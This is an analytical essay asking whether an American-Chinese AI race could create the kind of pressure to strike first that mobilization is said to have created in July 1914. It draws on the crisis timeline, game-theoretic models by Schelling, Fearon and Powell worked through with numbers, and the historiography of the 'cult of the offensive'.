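# Could an AI race create pressure to strike first, as mobilization is said to have done in 1914?

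## The July Crisis and the question it raises about AI

The July Crisis was the five weeks of diplomacy, threats and military preparation between the murder of an Austrian archduke on 28 June 1914 and Britain's entry into a general European war on 4 August. Van Evera's lecture notes for an MIT course, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, give an estimate of about 26 million people killed in the war, half of them civilians.

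According to one well-known account, a Balkan quarrel grew so large so fast because Europe's general staffs believed that whoever mobilized or attacked first would gain a large advantage. Governments that might have preferred peace were therefore afraid to wait. Historians disagree about how much of this is true. The same fear might arise in the competition between the United States and China to build advanced AI if leaders in both countries came to believe that the state which moved first with AI would win and the other would have no chance to recover.

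### From Sarajevo to a European war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. The chief of Serbia's military intelligence had trained and armed three of the assassins, as Van Evera notes, though nobody in Vienna knew it at the time. Austrian leaders wanted to use the murder as grounds for destroying Serbia. On 5 and 6 July Germany agreed to back them, and promised to fight Russia if it came to Serbia's defence. Historians call this the "blank cheque". Most of the Germans involved thought the chance of war with Russia was about even.

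Little then happened in public for more than two weeks, until Austria-Hungary presented its demands.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary hands Serbia an ultimatum and allows 48 hours for an answer. |
| 25 July | Serbia mobilizes and accepts most of the demands, but not all. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations and orders a partial mobilization against Serbia. Russia and France begin preliminary military measures. |
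| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Austrian guns shell Belgrade. Russia orders a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only. |
| 30 July | At about 4 p.m. Russia decides on full mobilization. |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization. Germany proclaims a state of "imminent danger of war" and gives Russia twelve hours to stop. |
| 1 August | France and Germany order general mobilization. Germany declares war on Russia. |
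| 2 August | German troops enter Luxembourg, and Germany demands passage through Belgium. Britain mobilizes its fleet. |
| 3 August | Belgium refuses. Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium. Britain mobilizes its army and, late in the evening, declares war on Germany. |

The first declaration of war came a month after the murder. Within another week, every great power in Europe except Italy was at war. The order of events in that week matters a good deal to the argument over blame, sometimes down to the hour. Germany formally ordered mobilization two days after Russia decided on full mobilization, but Van Evera puts Germany's decision to abandon a brief peace effort and mobilize fully at about 1 p.m. on 30 July, some three hours before Russia's decision.

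### What mobilization involved

In peacetime a continental power kept only part of its army in uniform, mostly young conscripts serving two or three years. The rest were reservists who had finished their service and gone back to farms and factories. Mobilization meant calling up these reservists and moving the whole army by rail to its war positions. The reservists travelled to depots, where they collected boots, rifles and ammunition. Officials requisitioned hundreds of thousands of horses to pull the guns and supply wagons. The railways stopped most civilian traffic and carried the units to the frontier on a fixed timetable that staff officers had worked out years ahead, train by train.

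Mobilization took time because reservists lived far from their depots and a railway line could carry only a limited number of trains a day. Germany and France each needed roughly two weeks. Russia needed more because it had longer distances to cover and fewer lines.

Van Evera, using figures from the historian Niall Ferguson, reports that mobilization multiplied the armies of Russia and France by 2.46 and those of Germany and Austria-Hungary by 2.82. A state that finished mobilizing when its neighbour had barely started would therefore face, for a few days, an army less than half as large as it might soon become. In Germany's case, mobilization also led directly to an attack, because the Schlieffen Plan, its plan for a two-front war, sent troops into Belgium almost at once.

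### Some terms

Political scientists have a vocabulary for situations like this, and much of the writing on AI and war borrows it.

A *first-move advantage* is the gain from acting before a rival rather than after it, whether by striking, mobilizing or, in the case of AI, deploying a system. *Crisis instability* is a condition in which the fear of being struck first gives states a reason to attack during a crisis, even if all of them would prefer peace. A first-move advantage, whether real or only believed, can lead to crisis instability when both sides know about it and each is unsure what the other will do. A small advantage may produce no instability if everyone expects the crisis to pass.

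The *security dilemma* is the problem that steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Even if Russia called up reservists purely as a precaution, the German general staff would have to plan for an army that was about to grow to two and a half times its size. The dilemma is worse under *offence dominance*, when attacking is easier or cheaper than defending, or is believed to be. Van Evera observes that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defender by 1914, but the general staffs still planned to attack. If a mistaken belief is enough to create the pressure, an AI system could be dangerous without conferring a decisive edge, as long as a frightened government thought it did.

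Public debate often confuses preemptive and preventive attacks. In a *preemptive attack*, the attacker strikes a rival because it believes the rival is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields on 5 June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships (historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack). In a *preventive attack*, the attacker strikes because it expects its rival to become stronger later, though the rival is not about to attack. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this description. The Bush administration called its doctrine preemption, but nobody had shown that an Iraqi attack was coming, and the fear was of weapons that Iraq might have some years later.

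The motive for preemption arises in a crisis and disappears if the crisis ends. A state with a preventive motive can act without a crisis, and good communication with its rival may not help, because the state may fully understand the rival's present intentions and still fear its future strength.

### Who is racing, and towards what

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for either, unlike mobilization in 1914, which a military attaché could observe by counting troop trains. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress that occurs when AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do faster research. Researchers dispute how far this loop could run. People who take the idea seriously place so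 much value on a lead of a few months because whoever enters the loop first might get further and further ahead of everyone else.

Ferguson's (2026) Hoover Institution working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous races, one among about five companies, of which perhaps only two really count, and the other between the United States and China. The American side of the race with China is largely in private hands, whereas the armies of 1914 belonged to the state. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, and names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of innovation.

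Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the talk of a race with China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles took notice at once, and technology companies soon used the rivalry to argue against regulation. The Trump administration has since made the race official language. It titled its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and its March 2026 legislative framework refers to a national strategy to achieve global AI dominance. Ferguson also quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if America does not win in AI, "then it's game over".

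Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, used much the same terms in May 2026 when it called on American policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in the most advanced capabilities. Four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed, while David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting a cartel. Anthropic's call for a lead and Amodei's call for a slowdown conflict less than they seem to. Amodei proposed common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments only as far as that proves possible. A slower race among American firms would leave the race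 between the two states largely unchanged.

Chinese officials speak more defensively, at least in public. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* about preventing risks from frontier technologies and giving special protection to national strategic assets. Ferguson calls the fear behind such language rational because the United States will probably reach AGI and superintelligence first.

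Some writers dispute the idea of an AI race. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticizes the American government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, and argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in the technology. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School at Cambridge, criticizes the arms-race metaphor itself. The finish line is the important point for the comparison with 1914. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, as firms and armies learn to use it, a state that comes second can live with the disadvantage and work to reduce it. Pressure to move first requires something closer to a threshold, or at least a government that believes in one.

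### The choice of historical comparison

Comparisons between the AI race and the years before 1914 are mostly not about mobilization. The clearest one, an essay by Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of the Oxford Internet Institute and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is about the naval race between Britain and Germany. *Foreign Affairs* published it in October 2026, and it also appeared in Russian as *Гегемония в кредит* (2026), or "Hegemony on Credit". In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship to carry only big guns as its main armament, which made Britain's existing battle fleet obsolete. The lead Britain had built up over a century shrank very quickly, because Germany could compete in the new class of ship from a nearly equal position. Britain had to roughly double its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as a Liberal government was taking on new social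 commitments such as old-age pensions.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt suggest, based on the dreadnought race, that the contest between Washington and Beijing may be decided by who can pay for it and not by who builds AGI first. That is a reasonable lesson, but it has little to do with striking first, which is the danger the July mobilizations illustrate. A battleship took years to build, so no government could win a crisis by starting one in the middle of it, whereas an army could nearly treble in a fortnight.

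*The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2026, deals more closely with the July Crisis. In it, James Lindsay interviews the historian Odd Arne Westad, who sees troubling similarities between the present and the years before the First World War: power spreading to new states, rising nationalism, and leaders who are comfortable with threatening war. Westad is especially frightened that some people before 1914 began to think that if war had to come, it had better come soon. In the terms above, that motive is preventive rather than preemptive. The article contains little about AI beyond a closing remark that it increasingly puts some decisions beyond human reach.

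Most writers on AI and war draw on the history of nuclear weapons rather than on 1914. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) looks to arms control for warnings about AI, beginning with the American and Soviet negotiations of 1963 over a nuclear test ban. Four months before his essay on dreadnoughts, Ferguson compared the present with the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He admits the comparison is imperfect, but he uses it to raise the fear of a first move. He was responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved able to find serious flaws in widely used software. Ferguson reasoned that the United States would have such a tool for at least six months before China did, so Beijing might be thinking of "getting its retaliation in first" before an American cyberattack. The obvious way would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of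 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

Ferguson calls this preemption, but it seems to be only partly that. Part of the argument is that America may be about to act, and part is that China's position grows more dangerous the longer it waits. Ferguson infers China's motive from its situation. The one Chinese official he quotes on the subject writes about protecting assets and doesn't mention seizing any.

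In a paper on international security, OpenAI instead compares AI to general-purpose advances such as the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to give a ship's longitude at sea. The chronometer began as an aid to trade and later changed naval warfare, though it was never a weapon. If AI is similar, it may greatly shift the balance of power without creating a particular week when a state must act or lose.

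The historian Adam Tooze distrusts comparisons between AI and past events. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that comparisons with the nuclear arms race or the Cold War tend to comfort people because everyone knows that those episodes ended tolerably well. He doubts that writers would invoke them so lightly if their endings had been nightmarish. This is a good objection to the nuclear comparison, but it has much less force against the July Crisis of 1914, which is not on his list and ended in a world war. The 1914 comparison is difficult for a different reason: historians have never agreed on an account of the crisis.

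### Two separate questions

Whether an AI race could create the pressure of July 1914 is partly a historical question about whether pressure to move first caused the war. Van Evera lists eight explanations that scholars have offered, among them militarism, alliances, nationalism and bungling by leaders. Only one concerns the explosive military situation, and he divides it into rigid mobilization plans, a general faith in the offensive, and the rush to mobilize before the other side. Only the last of these is first-move pressure in the strict sense. Historians who think that German leaders chose war deliberately can explain the war without it.

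The other question, about the present, is whether AI would give the United States or China a reason to act first in a crisis. That depends on what the technology can do, what each government believes it can do, and whether a state that moved second could still defend itself or hit back. The history of 1914 cannot settle this. Mobilization might have been as dangerous as the standard story has it, and AI might still turn out to resemble the chronometer. AI could also create a pressure to strike that no government felt in 1914. But the July Crisis is the case that people cite to show that such pressure can start a great war against the wishes of those who fight it. If it fails as an example, the warning about AI has to rest on theory and the technology alone.

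## How an advantage to moving first can cause war

Two governments that both prefer peace can still end up at war, even if neither is reckless or confused about its own interests. Political scientists have identified several ways this can happen, and three bear on AI. Two explain preemptive attacks, and the third explains preventive ones.

### The fear of being struck first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of what the other feared could drive two rational players to war. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and it became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave,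 but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

To see when attacking makes sense, we can assign each outcome a loss, with peace at zero. Let *a* be a state's loss if it strikes first while its rival holds back. This is above zero because even a successful surprise attack does the state some harm and brings a war it would rather have avoided. Let *b* be its loss if it is struck while holding back, and *m* its loss if both strike at once.

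| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | *b* = 100 |
| **State strikes** | *a* = 20 | *m* = 60 |

If the rival will strike with probability *p*, the average loss is *pb* from waiting and (1 − *p*)*a* + *pm* from striking. Striking has the smaller average loss once *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b* − *m*). With the numbers in the table, this threshold is 20/60, or one third, where both choices have an average loss of about 33.

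Now suppose the rival acquires a weapon that makes a surprise attack much more damaging, so that *b* rises to 160. The threshold falls to 20/120, or one sixth. The state now has reason to attack on a weaker suspicion, even if the rival is no more hostile than before.

Schelling interprets the general formula as comparing two mistakes. A side that attacks a rival that would have held back is worse off by *a*, which is 20 here. A side that waits for a rival that then strikes is worse off by *b* − *m*, the difference between being struck unprepared and fighting on equal terms, which is 40 in the first case and 100 in the second. If a war would be equally ruinous whoever began it, *b* equals *m*, the threshold is 1, and neither side has a reason to strike first, however terrible the war would be.

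In Schelling's model of two calculating players, fear of attack either added nothing to the risk of war or made war certain. He had expected something more like a spiral, in which each player reasons that its rival may attack out of fear, so it had better attack too. He gave each player a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, a blunder or an accident. With his payoffs, a player would attack in self-defence if its rival's chance of such an attack was above one half. When both players' chances were 0.2, both chose to wait, and the only risk of war came from those mistaken attacks. When he raised one player's chance to 0.8, the other attacked. The more dangerous player foresaw this and attacked as well, though it would have waited if it could have trusted its rival to wait.

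The table above shows the same pattern. A 20 per cent chance that a rival will attack is too low to make striking first the better choice when the threshold is one third, but high enough when the threshold is one sixth.

A spiral does appear once Schelling adds a warning system, which can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or the reverse. For a given budget, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it attacks because of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both settle at 4 per cent. If the fraction is nine tenths instead of half, both settle at 20 per cent, and if each side adds the other's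 full chance, the chances keep rising.

Both sides would gain by agreeing to react more slowly, but neither could check that the other had kept the agreement, because an inspector who can count radar stations still can't see how long a commander will wait to be sure that an attack is real.

Schelling's remedy was to protect the weapons that would be used in retaliation. Two gunfighters who can each kill the other are quick to draw. If each were sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. The nuclear equivalent is a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing any first attack. It changes two of the numbers in the table. Being struck unprepared is no longer much worse than a mutual exchange, so *b* might fall to 70. Striking first now brings certain retaliation, so *a* might rise to 50. With *m* still at 60, the threshold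 rises to 50/60, and a state would strike only if it thought the chance of being attacked was at least five in six. By the same reasoning, Schelling thought that 200 bombers safe from attack could be worth as much as 2,000 that each had a one in ten chance of surviving.

### When no settlement is safe

In Schelling's example, neither side gains by attacking a rival that will hold back, but neither is confident that the other will hold back. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that this alone starts many wars. He thinks two governments with no other problem could simply talk, and he finds it far-fetched that they would fail to reach the peace both wanted.

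He then considers a harder case, in which two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce it, a promise to leave each other alone would not hold, because either man would gain by breaking it. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because a dead man can't retaliate.

Fearon measures states' gains and losses as shares of whatever is in dispute, so the whole is worth 1. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, except that each has a 0.6 probability of winning if it attacks first and 0.4 if it is attacked. Each would also lose 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins. A can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 from attacking, and will keep to any settlement that gives it at least that much. The same is true of B. Together they need 0.90, which leaves 0.10 to spare, so any division between 45:55 and 55:45 will hold.

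If war instead costs each side only 0.08, an attack is worth 0.52 to each of them. A settlement would have to give them 1.04 in total to keep both from attacking, but there is only 1 to divide, so under any settlement at least one side would do better by attacking. In general, a peaceful settlement can hold only if the gap between a state's chance of winning when it strikes first and its chance when it is struck first is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. The gap is 0.2 in both cases, while the combined costs are 0.30 in the first and 0.16 in the second.

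Both states in the second case would still be better off with peace. If they attacked each other at the same moment, each would have an even chance of winning, worth 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42, whereas an equal division gives each of them 0.50. Fearon argues that such bargains always exist, because war destroys something and the two sides can't both have the advantage of going first. But a state that has agreed to take 0.50 can get 0.52 by breaking the agreement and attacking first.

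Fearon also points out that people use "offensive advantage" to mean three things, and that only one of them, a better chance of winning for the side that attacks, creates this trap. If attacking only takes fewer resources than defending, the range of workable settlements shrinks, but the same problem doesn't arise. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war may even become rarer, because governments that care above all about survival will be more afraid of it. So AI would create this trap only if it gave the side that attacks first a better chance of winning, not if it favoured the offence only in one of the other ways.

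The advantage of striking first has perhaps never exceeded the costs of war. If it did, two states would fight whatever their dispute, and would have done so as soon as the technology that created the advantage appeared. Fearon observes that even the leaders of July 1914, who seem to have held extreme views about the value of striking first, had until then lived at peace with the same military technology. He thinks first-strike advantages usually make war more likely by leaving less room for a deal. In the example with costs of 0.15, any division from 35:65 to 65:35 would hold if there were no advantage in going first. A gap of 0.2 cuts the width of that range from 0.30 to 0.10. A misjudgement or threatening troop movement that would not have led to war under the wider range may then be enough to start one.

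The political scientist Robert Powell went further in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), building games that remain completely stable although striking first brings an advantage. He concluded that stability depends on several factors working together and that the usual theory focuses too narrowly on one of them. For example, with Schelling's numbers, the penalty of 40 for waiting when the other side attacks does not lead either side to strike as long as each puts the chance of attack below one third. Keeping that estimate low can therefore be as valuable as changing the weapons.

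### Striking before a rival grows stronger

Both calculations so far concern a single crisis. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) looks at states that have to divide something repeatedly while power shifts between them. The rising state would like to keep its rival from attacking by promising to be generous later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it has grown stronger. A rising state's inability to promise credibly that it will not use its future strength is called the commitment problem.

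A two-year example shows how it leads to war. A declining state and a rising rival must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another next year, and the rival makes the offers. The declining state would win a war fought now with probability 0.7, and the winner would take both prizes. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens, and neither side discounts the future. If the declining state attacks now, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

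If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rival will offer just enough to make fighting pointless. If the declining state's chance of winning will by then be 0.5, it can expect an offer of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, for a total of up to 1.4. That is more than the 1.3 it expects from attacking now, so the two can avoid war, and the rival needs to hand over only 0.9 this year. If the chance will instead be 0.3, next year's offer will be 0.2 and the total can't exceed 1.2, so the declining state attacks. The dividing line is a chance of 0.4, where waiting and attacking are both worth 1.3.

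This also leaves the rival worse off. If it could make a binding promise to give 0.3 next year instead of 0.2, there would be no war, and it would keep 0.7 over the two years, more than the 0.5 it can expect from fighting.

Both sides here correctly judge who is stronger now, who will be stronger next year and how much damage a war would do. The declining state need not believe that its rival will ever attack. Fearon, who analysed preventive war in similar terms, says that such a state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

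The 0.4 threshold depends on which state makes next year's offers. If the declining state made them, it would keep what both sides saved by not fighting. It could then get 0.1 more than its chance of winning, instead of 0.1 less, and would attack only if that chance was going to fall below 0.2.

Powell's general condition is that war follows when power shifts in one step by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. The condition is easier to meet when the rivalry has no fixed end and both sides are patient. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits and a state's chance of winning is about to drop by *D*, the state attacks when *D*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. With a tenth of the benefits destroyed, it attacks if the drop is more than about 0.11, compared with 0.3 in the two-year example. The threshold is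 lower because one year's concessions can't make up for a long future of weakness. A government that expected the winner of an AI race to stay ahead for good would be closer to this case than to the two-year one.

Powell also shows that a first-strike advantage can cause war in the same way. A state that negotiates gives its rival a chance to attack first, so holding back shifts power to the rival. Powell's formula gives the same results for Fearon's two cases if the first-strike gap of 0.2 replaces *D*. When war destroys 0.30 in total, 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14, which is well below 0.30. When war destroys 0.16, 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.168, which is just above 0.16.

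In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) replies that shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. The rising state could agree to rise less, and states have created demilitarized zones and given up armament programmes for this reason. In the example, the rival could slow its build-up so that the declining state's chance fell only to 0.4. This seems right, and Fearon makes a similar suggestion, but it works only if the rising state can give up strength in a way that is visible to the other side and hard to reverse. Demilitarized zones meet these conditions better than limits on research programmes do.

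It is also unclear how often power shifts fast enough to cause war. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, admits that the required shift looks suspiciously large, since a state that expects to lose power can offset part of the shift by spending more on arms. He leaves open how important the mechanism is. Fearon is more confident. He thinks preventive motives are more common than preemptive ones, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

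The theory also fails to explain why some rising states go to war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that rising states never start wars in the standard models, because they do better by waiting. But Monteiro and Debs count Germany and Japan in the Second World War among the weak and rising states that went to war.

### Mobilizing first and striking first

These models count only an attack as a first move. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera distinguishes two kinds of first-move advantage. A first-strike advantage goes to the first side to use force, as when Israel attacked Egypt in 1967. A first-mobilization advantage goes to the first side to get its forces ready. His example is Russia's mobilization in 1914, and his reading of that crisis is a large part of the case for blaming the war on military plans.

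Mobilization doesn't directly hurt anyone, so an advantage to mobilizing first causes war through the actions that follow. A rival that can't keep pace may strike before the mobilization is well under way. The side that finishes first may strike while the other is still unready. If both finish without fighting, one may attack because its forces will deteriorate sooner or because it can't afford to keep them in the field. The rival may also take the mobilization as a sign that an attack is coming. Van Evera considers an advantage to mobilizing first and an advantage to striking first almost equally dangerous. The distinction matters for AI because deploying a system early would often resemble mobilization more than a strike.

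Van Evera then looks for these mechanisms in history and finds mixed support for the theory. Schelling's reciprocal fear was very rare, with only one weak instance in Van Evera's survey. States often attack because they expect to be attacked, but they seldom attribute the other side's hostility to fear of them. Van Evera nevertheless argues that seven major wars since 1740 can plausibly be attributed to first-move advantages, real or imagined. These include Hitler's attack on Norway in 1940, which was largely meant to forestall a British landing, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, in which Egypt's plan depended on surprise.

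He considers secrecy the greatest danger. A state that needs surprise can't explain its grievances clearly or show its strength, because either would put its enemy on guard. In early October 1950 China openly warned the United States not to send troops into North Korea. Then General Douglas MacArthur's army pushed north in two columns strung out along mountain roads, and Mao Zedong saw a chance to destroy it. China fell almost silent. Its troops fought briefly and then disappeared, and they released 27 wounded prisoners to make it look as if they were short of supplies and retreating. American officials concluded that the Chinese force was weak and the earlier warnings had been a bluff. China launched its surprise attack on 26 November. A clear ultimatum might have stopped the American advance, but it would also have ruined the surprise that China's plan depended on.

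Haste does similar damage, because diplomats have to finish negotiating before one side strikes. The fear of provoking an attack also does damage, because it discourages states from preparing to defend themselves. In 1941 Stalin left Soviet border fortifications unmanned to avoid giving Germany a pretext, and this made the invasion easier.

Critics have answered that preemptive wars hardly ever happen. Van Evera's wider list of dangers partly answers this objection, because a war caused by concealment or rushed diplomacy may not look preemptive. The three cases he tests in detail, which include Korea, are good evidence that the mechanisms operate. But he chose them partly because each involved a large first-move advantage, real or perceived, so they can't show how many crises with a similar advantage ended peacefully.

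### What governments believe

Governments in a crisis can only estimate the quantities in these models. They have to guess a rival's intentions to judge how likely it is to strike, and they have to forecast their chance of winning a war next year. How much they would lose if struck, and the odds of winning after a first strike, depend on weapons that may never have been used in war. Because governments act on these estimates, mistaken ones can create the same pressure to strike first as accurate ones.

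Suppose that war costs each side 0.08, as in Fearon's second case, but that striking first brings no advantage. Each state has an even chance of winning, so an equal division should leave neither with a reason to attack. But A's generals believe that a surprise attack would win with probability 0.7, so A insists on at least 0.62. B, which judges the odds correctly, needs at least 0.42. The demands again add up to 1.04, so A's mistake has ruled out a settlement that both should have accepted.

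The other two models are equally sensitive to mistaken estimates. In Schelling's first example, a government that thinks the chance of attack is 40 per cent will strike, even if the true chance is 5 per cent. In the two-year example, a declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3, even if the chance would really have been 0.5 and peace was possible.

According to Van Evera, real first-move advantages are rare, especially in modern times, but governments often exaggerate their size, and they have mattered mostly through this mistaken belief. If he is right, assessing the risk of war requires knowing both what an AI system can do and what officials and generals in Washington and Beijing have been told it can do.

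Better information doesn't help equally in all three cases. It can correct a false belief about weapons, and it can reassure a rival who fears an attack that nobody is planning. Schelling thought it could be more important to let an enemy see that no attack was coming than to keep him guessing. But if a declining state is right about its future, better information will only confirm its reason to attack.

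### Remedies that work against each other

Preemption and prevention also call for different policies, and a policy that helps with one can make the other worse.

The standard way to prevent preemption is to protect each state's forces against surprise attack, but a secure force takes years to build. Suppose a state could disarm its rival today and learns that the rival will have missiles safe from attack in two years. The first state's chance of winning a war might then fall from 0.7 to 0.3. Once the missiles are in place, neither side will have much reason to strike first. Until then, the stronger state has a reason to attack that it would not have had if the rival had left its forces exposed.

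Conversely, a declining state's efforts to avoid decline can give its rival more reason to strike first. The state can build more weapons, keep them at higher readiness and shorten the time it needs to use them. If this works, its chance of winning next year stays high enough that it has no preventive motive to attack. But weapons able to destroy the rival's forces increase what the rival would lose by being struck first. In Schelling's example, an increase in that loss from 100 to 160 halved the threshold for preemption.

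A low limit on weapons can also leave both sides less secure against a first strike. Schelling points out that concern about surprise attack may be a reason for a treaty to allow more missiles rather than fewer. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 200 missiles, an attacker that fires all of them can expect to leave the other side with 100, just enough for deterrence. If both have 400, the attacker would need 800, two for each target, to achieve the same result.

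Removing the temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons may make conventional war more likely. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically lowers the probability of conventional war, because states avoid small fights that might set off a nuclear one. NATO relied on a similar effect in the Cold War when it threatened to use nuclear weapons first if its conventional defences in Europe collapsed. The threat was believable only if the United States would gain something by going first. Van Evera thinks first-strike advantages very rarely bring benefits of this kind, and he knows of no other case in which a state used one to strengthen its defences.

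## The case that offensive plans and timetables caused the war of 1914

The July Crisis is the usual example of governments exaggerating the advantage of moving first. In one well-known version of the argument, the British historian A. J. P. Taylor held that the general staffs' railway timetables pulled governments into a war they had been trying to deter. In another, Van Evera and the political scientist Jack Snyder, in companion articles of 1984, traced the war to a belief shared across Europe that attacking was easier than defending. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that this belief was a principal cause of the war, and that many of the other causes historians list were symptoms of it.

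### A mistaken faith in the attack

By 1914 machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders an advantage, and so, less obviously, did railways. In 1870 Prussia moved nearly half a million men, with their horses and guns, towards the French frontier in 11 days, according to HistoryNet. But once the Prussians marched into France they left their rail depots behind, and supplies had to follow by wagon. A retreating defender falls back along railways that still work and can use them to move troops to threatened points.

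European officers had seen the new weapons used in the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The lesson was less clear then than it looks now, because Japanese infantry did storm entrenched positions, though with terrible losses. General Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff from 1891, concluded from that war that attackers would have to try harder.

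Some of the arguments for attacking were very weak. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better firearms helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. The calculation is only right if a man running across a field shoots as well as a man in a trench and is no easier to hit. If instead one in 50 of the defenders' bullets hits someone, but only one in 500 of the attackers' bullets does, then at one shot a minute the defenders hit 20 men and the attackers hit 4. At ten shots a minute they hit 200 and 40, so faster fire increases the defenders' advantage from 16 men a minute to 160.

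Other officers relied on morale. A French captain wrote that attacking "doubles the energy of the troops", and British officers thought that spirit counted for more than firepower. Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French army in 1914, admitted in his memoirs that there had been a somewhat unreasoning "cult of the offensive". Van Evera (1985), in *Why Cooperation Failed in 1914*, notes that even Belgium was affected. On 2 or 3 August, the deputy head of its general staff reportedly advised the king to invade Germany and march on Cologne.

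### Why general staffs preferred to attack

Foch's calculation was too weak to have persuaded anyone who didn't already want to believe it. Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, attributes that desire to the needs of armies as organizations. An attacker can choose the time and place and plan in advance, whereas a defender has to improvise. Because officers train for war, they tend to think it likely, so fighting before an enemy grows stronger seems sensible to them. An offensive plan also leaves diplomats little to do once fighting starts. And an army that promises a short, victorious war wins more money and prestige than one that promises a long stalemate.

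Snyder thinks these preferences became dangerous where civilians had lost control of military planning. In Germany, he writes, the general staff treated war plans as its private business. When Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow found out that the army meant to march through neutral Belgium, he deferred to Schlieffen. The staff also manipulated its war games. Games at the turn of the century had shown that a small German force could hold off a French attack. In 1912 the staff tested a plan to send the main army against Russia instead. The French broke through in the west, but only because the organizers had given the attackers Belgian and Dutch troops and cut the number of German defenders.

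In France the dispute was over conscription. Republican politicians wanted shorter military service. They distrusted the officer corps, especially after the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted a Jewish officer of treason on false evidence. Both sides agreed that short-service conscripts were fit only for defence, so officers who wanted longer service had a reason to insist that France must attack. In 1911 their faction forced out the commander-in-chief when he proposed a defensive line along the Belgian border, and Joffre replaced him. Two years later France went back to three-year service.

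Nobody in Russia could settle an argument between the generals over where to attack. Yuri Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany because he feared that France would fall without help. Mikhail Alekseev and most of the field commanders wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. So Russia adopted both offensives, though it had too few men for either.

It may seem suspicious that three unrelated quarrels all produced the same doctrine. Snyder answers that staffs read the same books and copied the armies they admired, and that one country's offensive plan frightened its neighbours into making their own. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, adds that generals need not want war for this to happen. Armies exaggerate how useful force is to secure budgets and independence. Civilians may then act on these exaggerations, and officers who repeat them for long enough may come to believe them.

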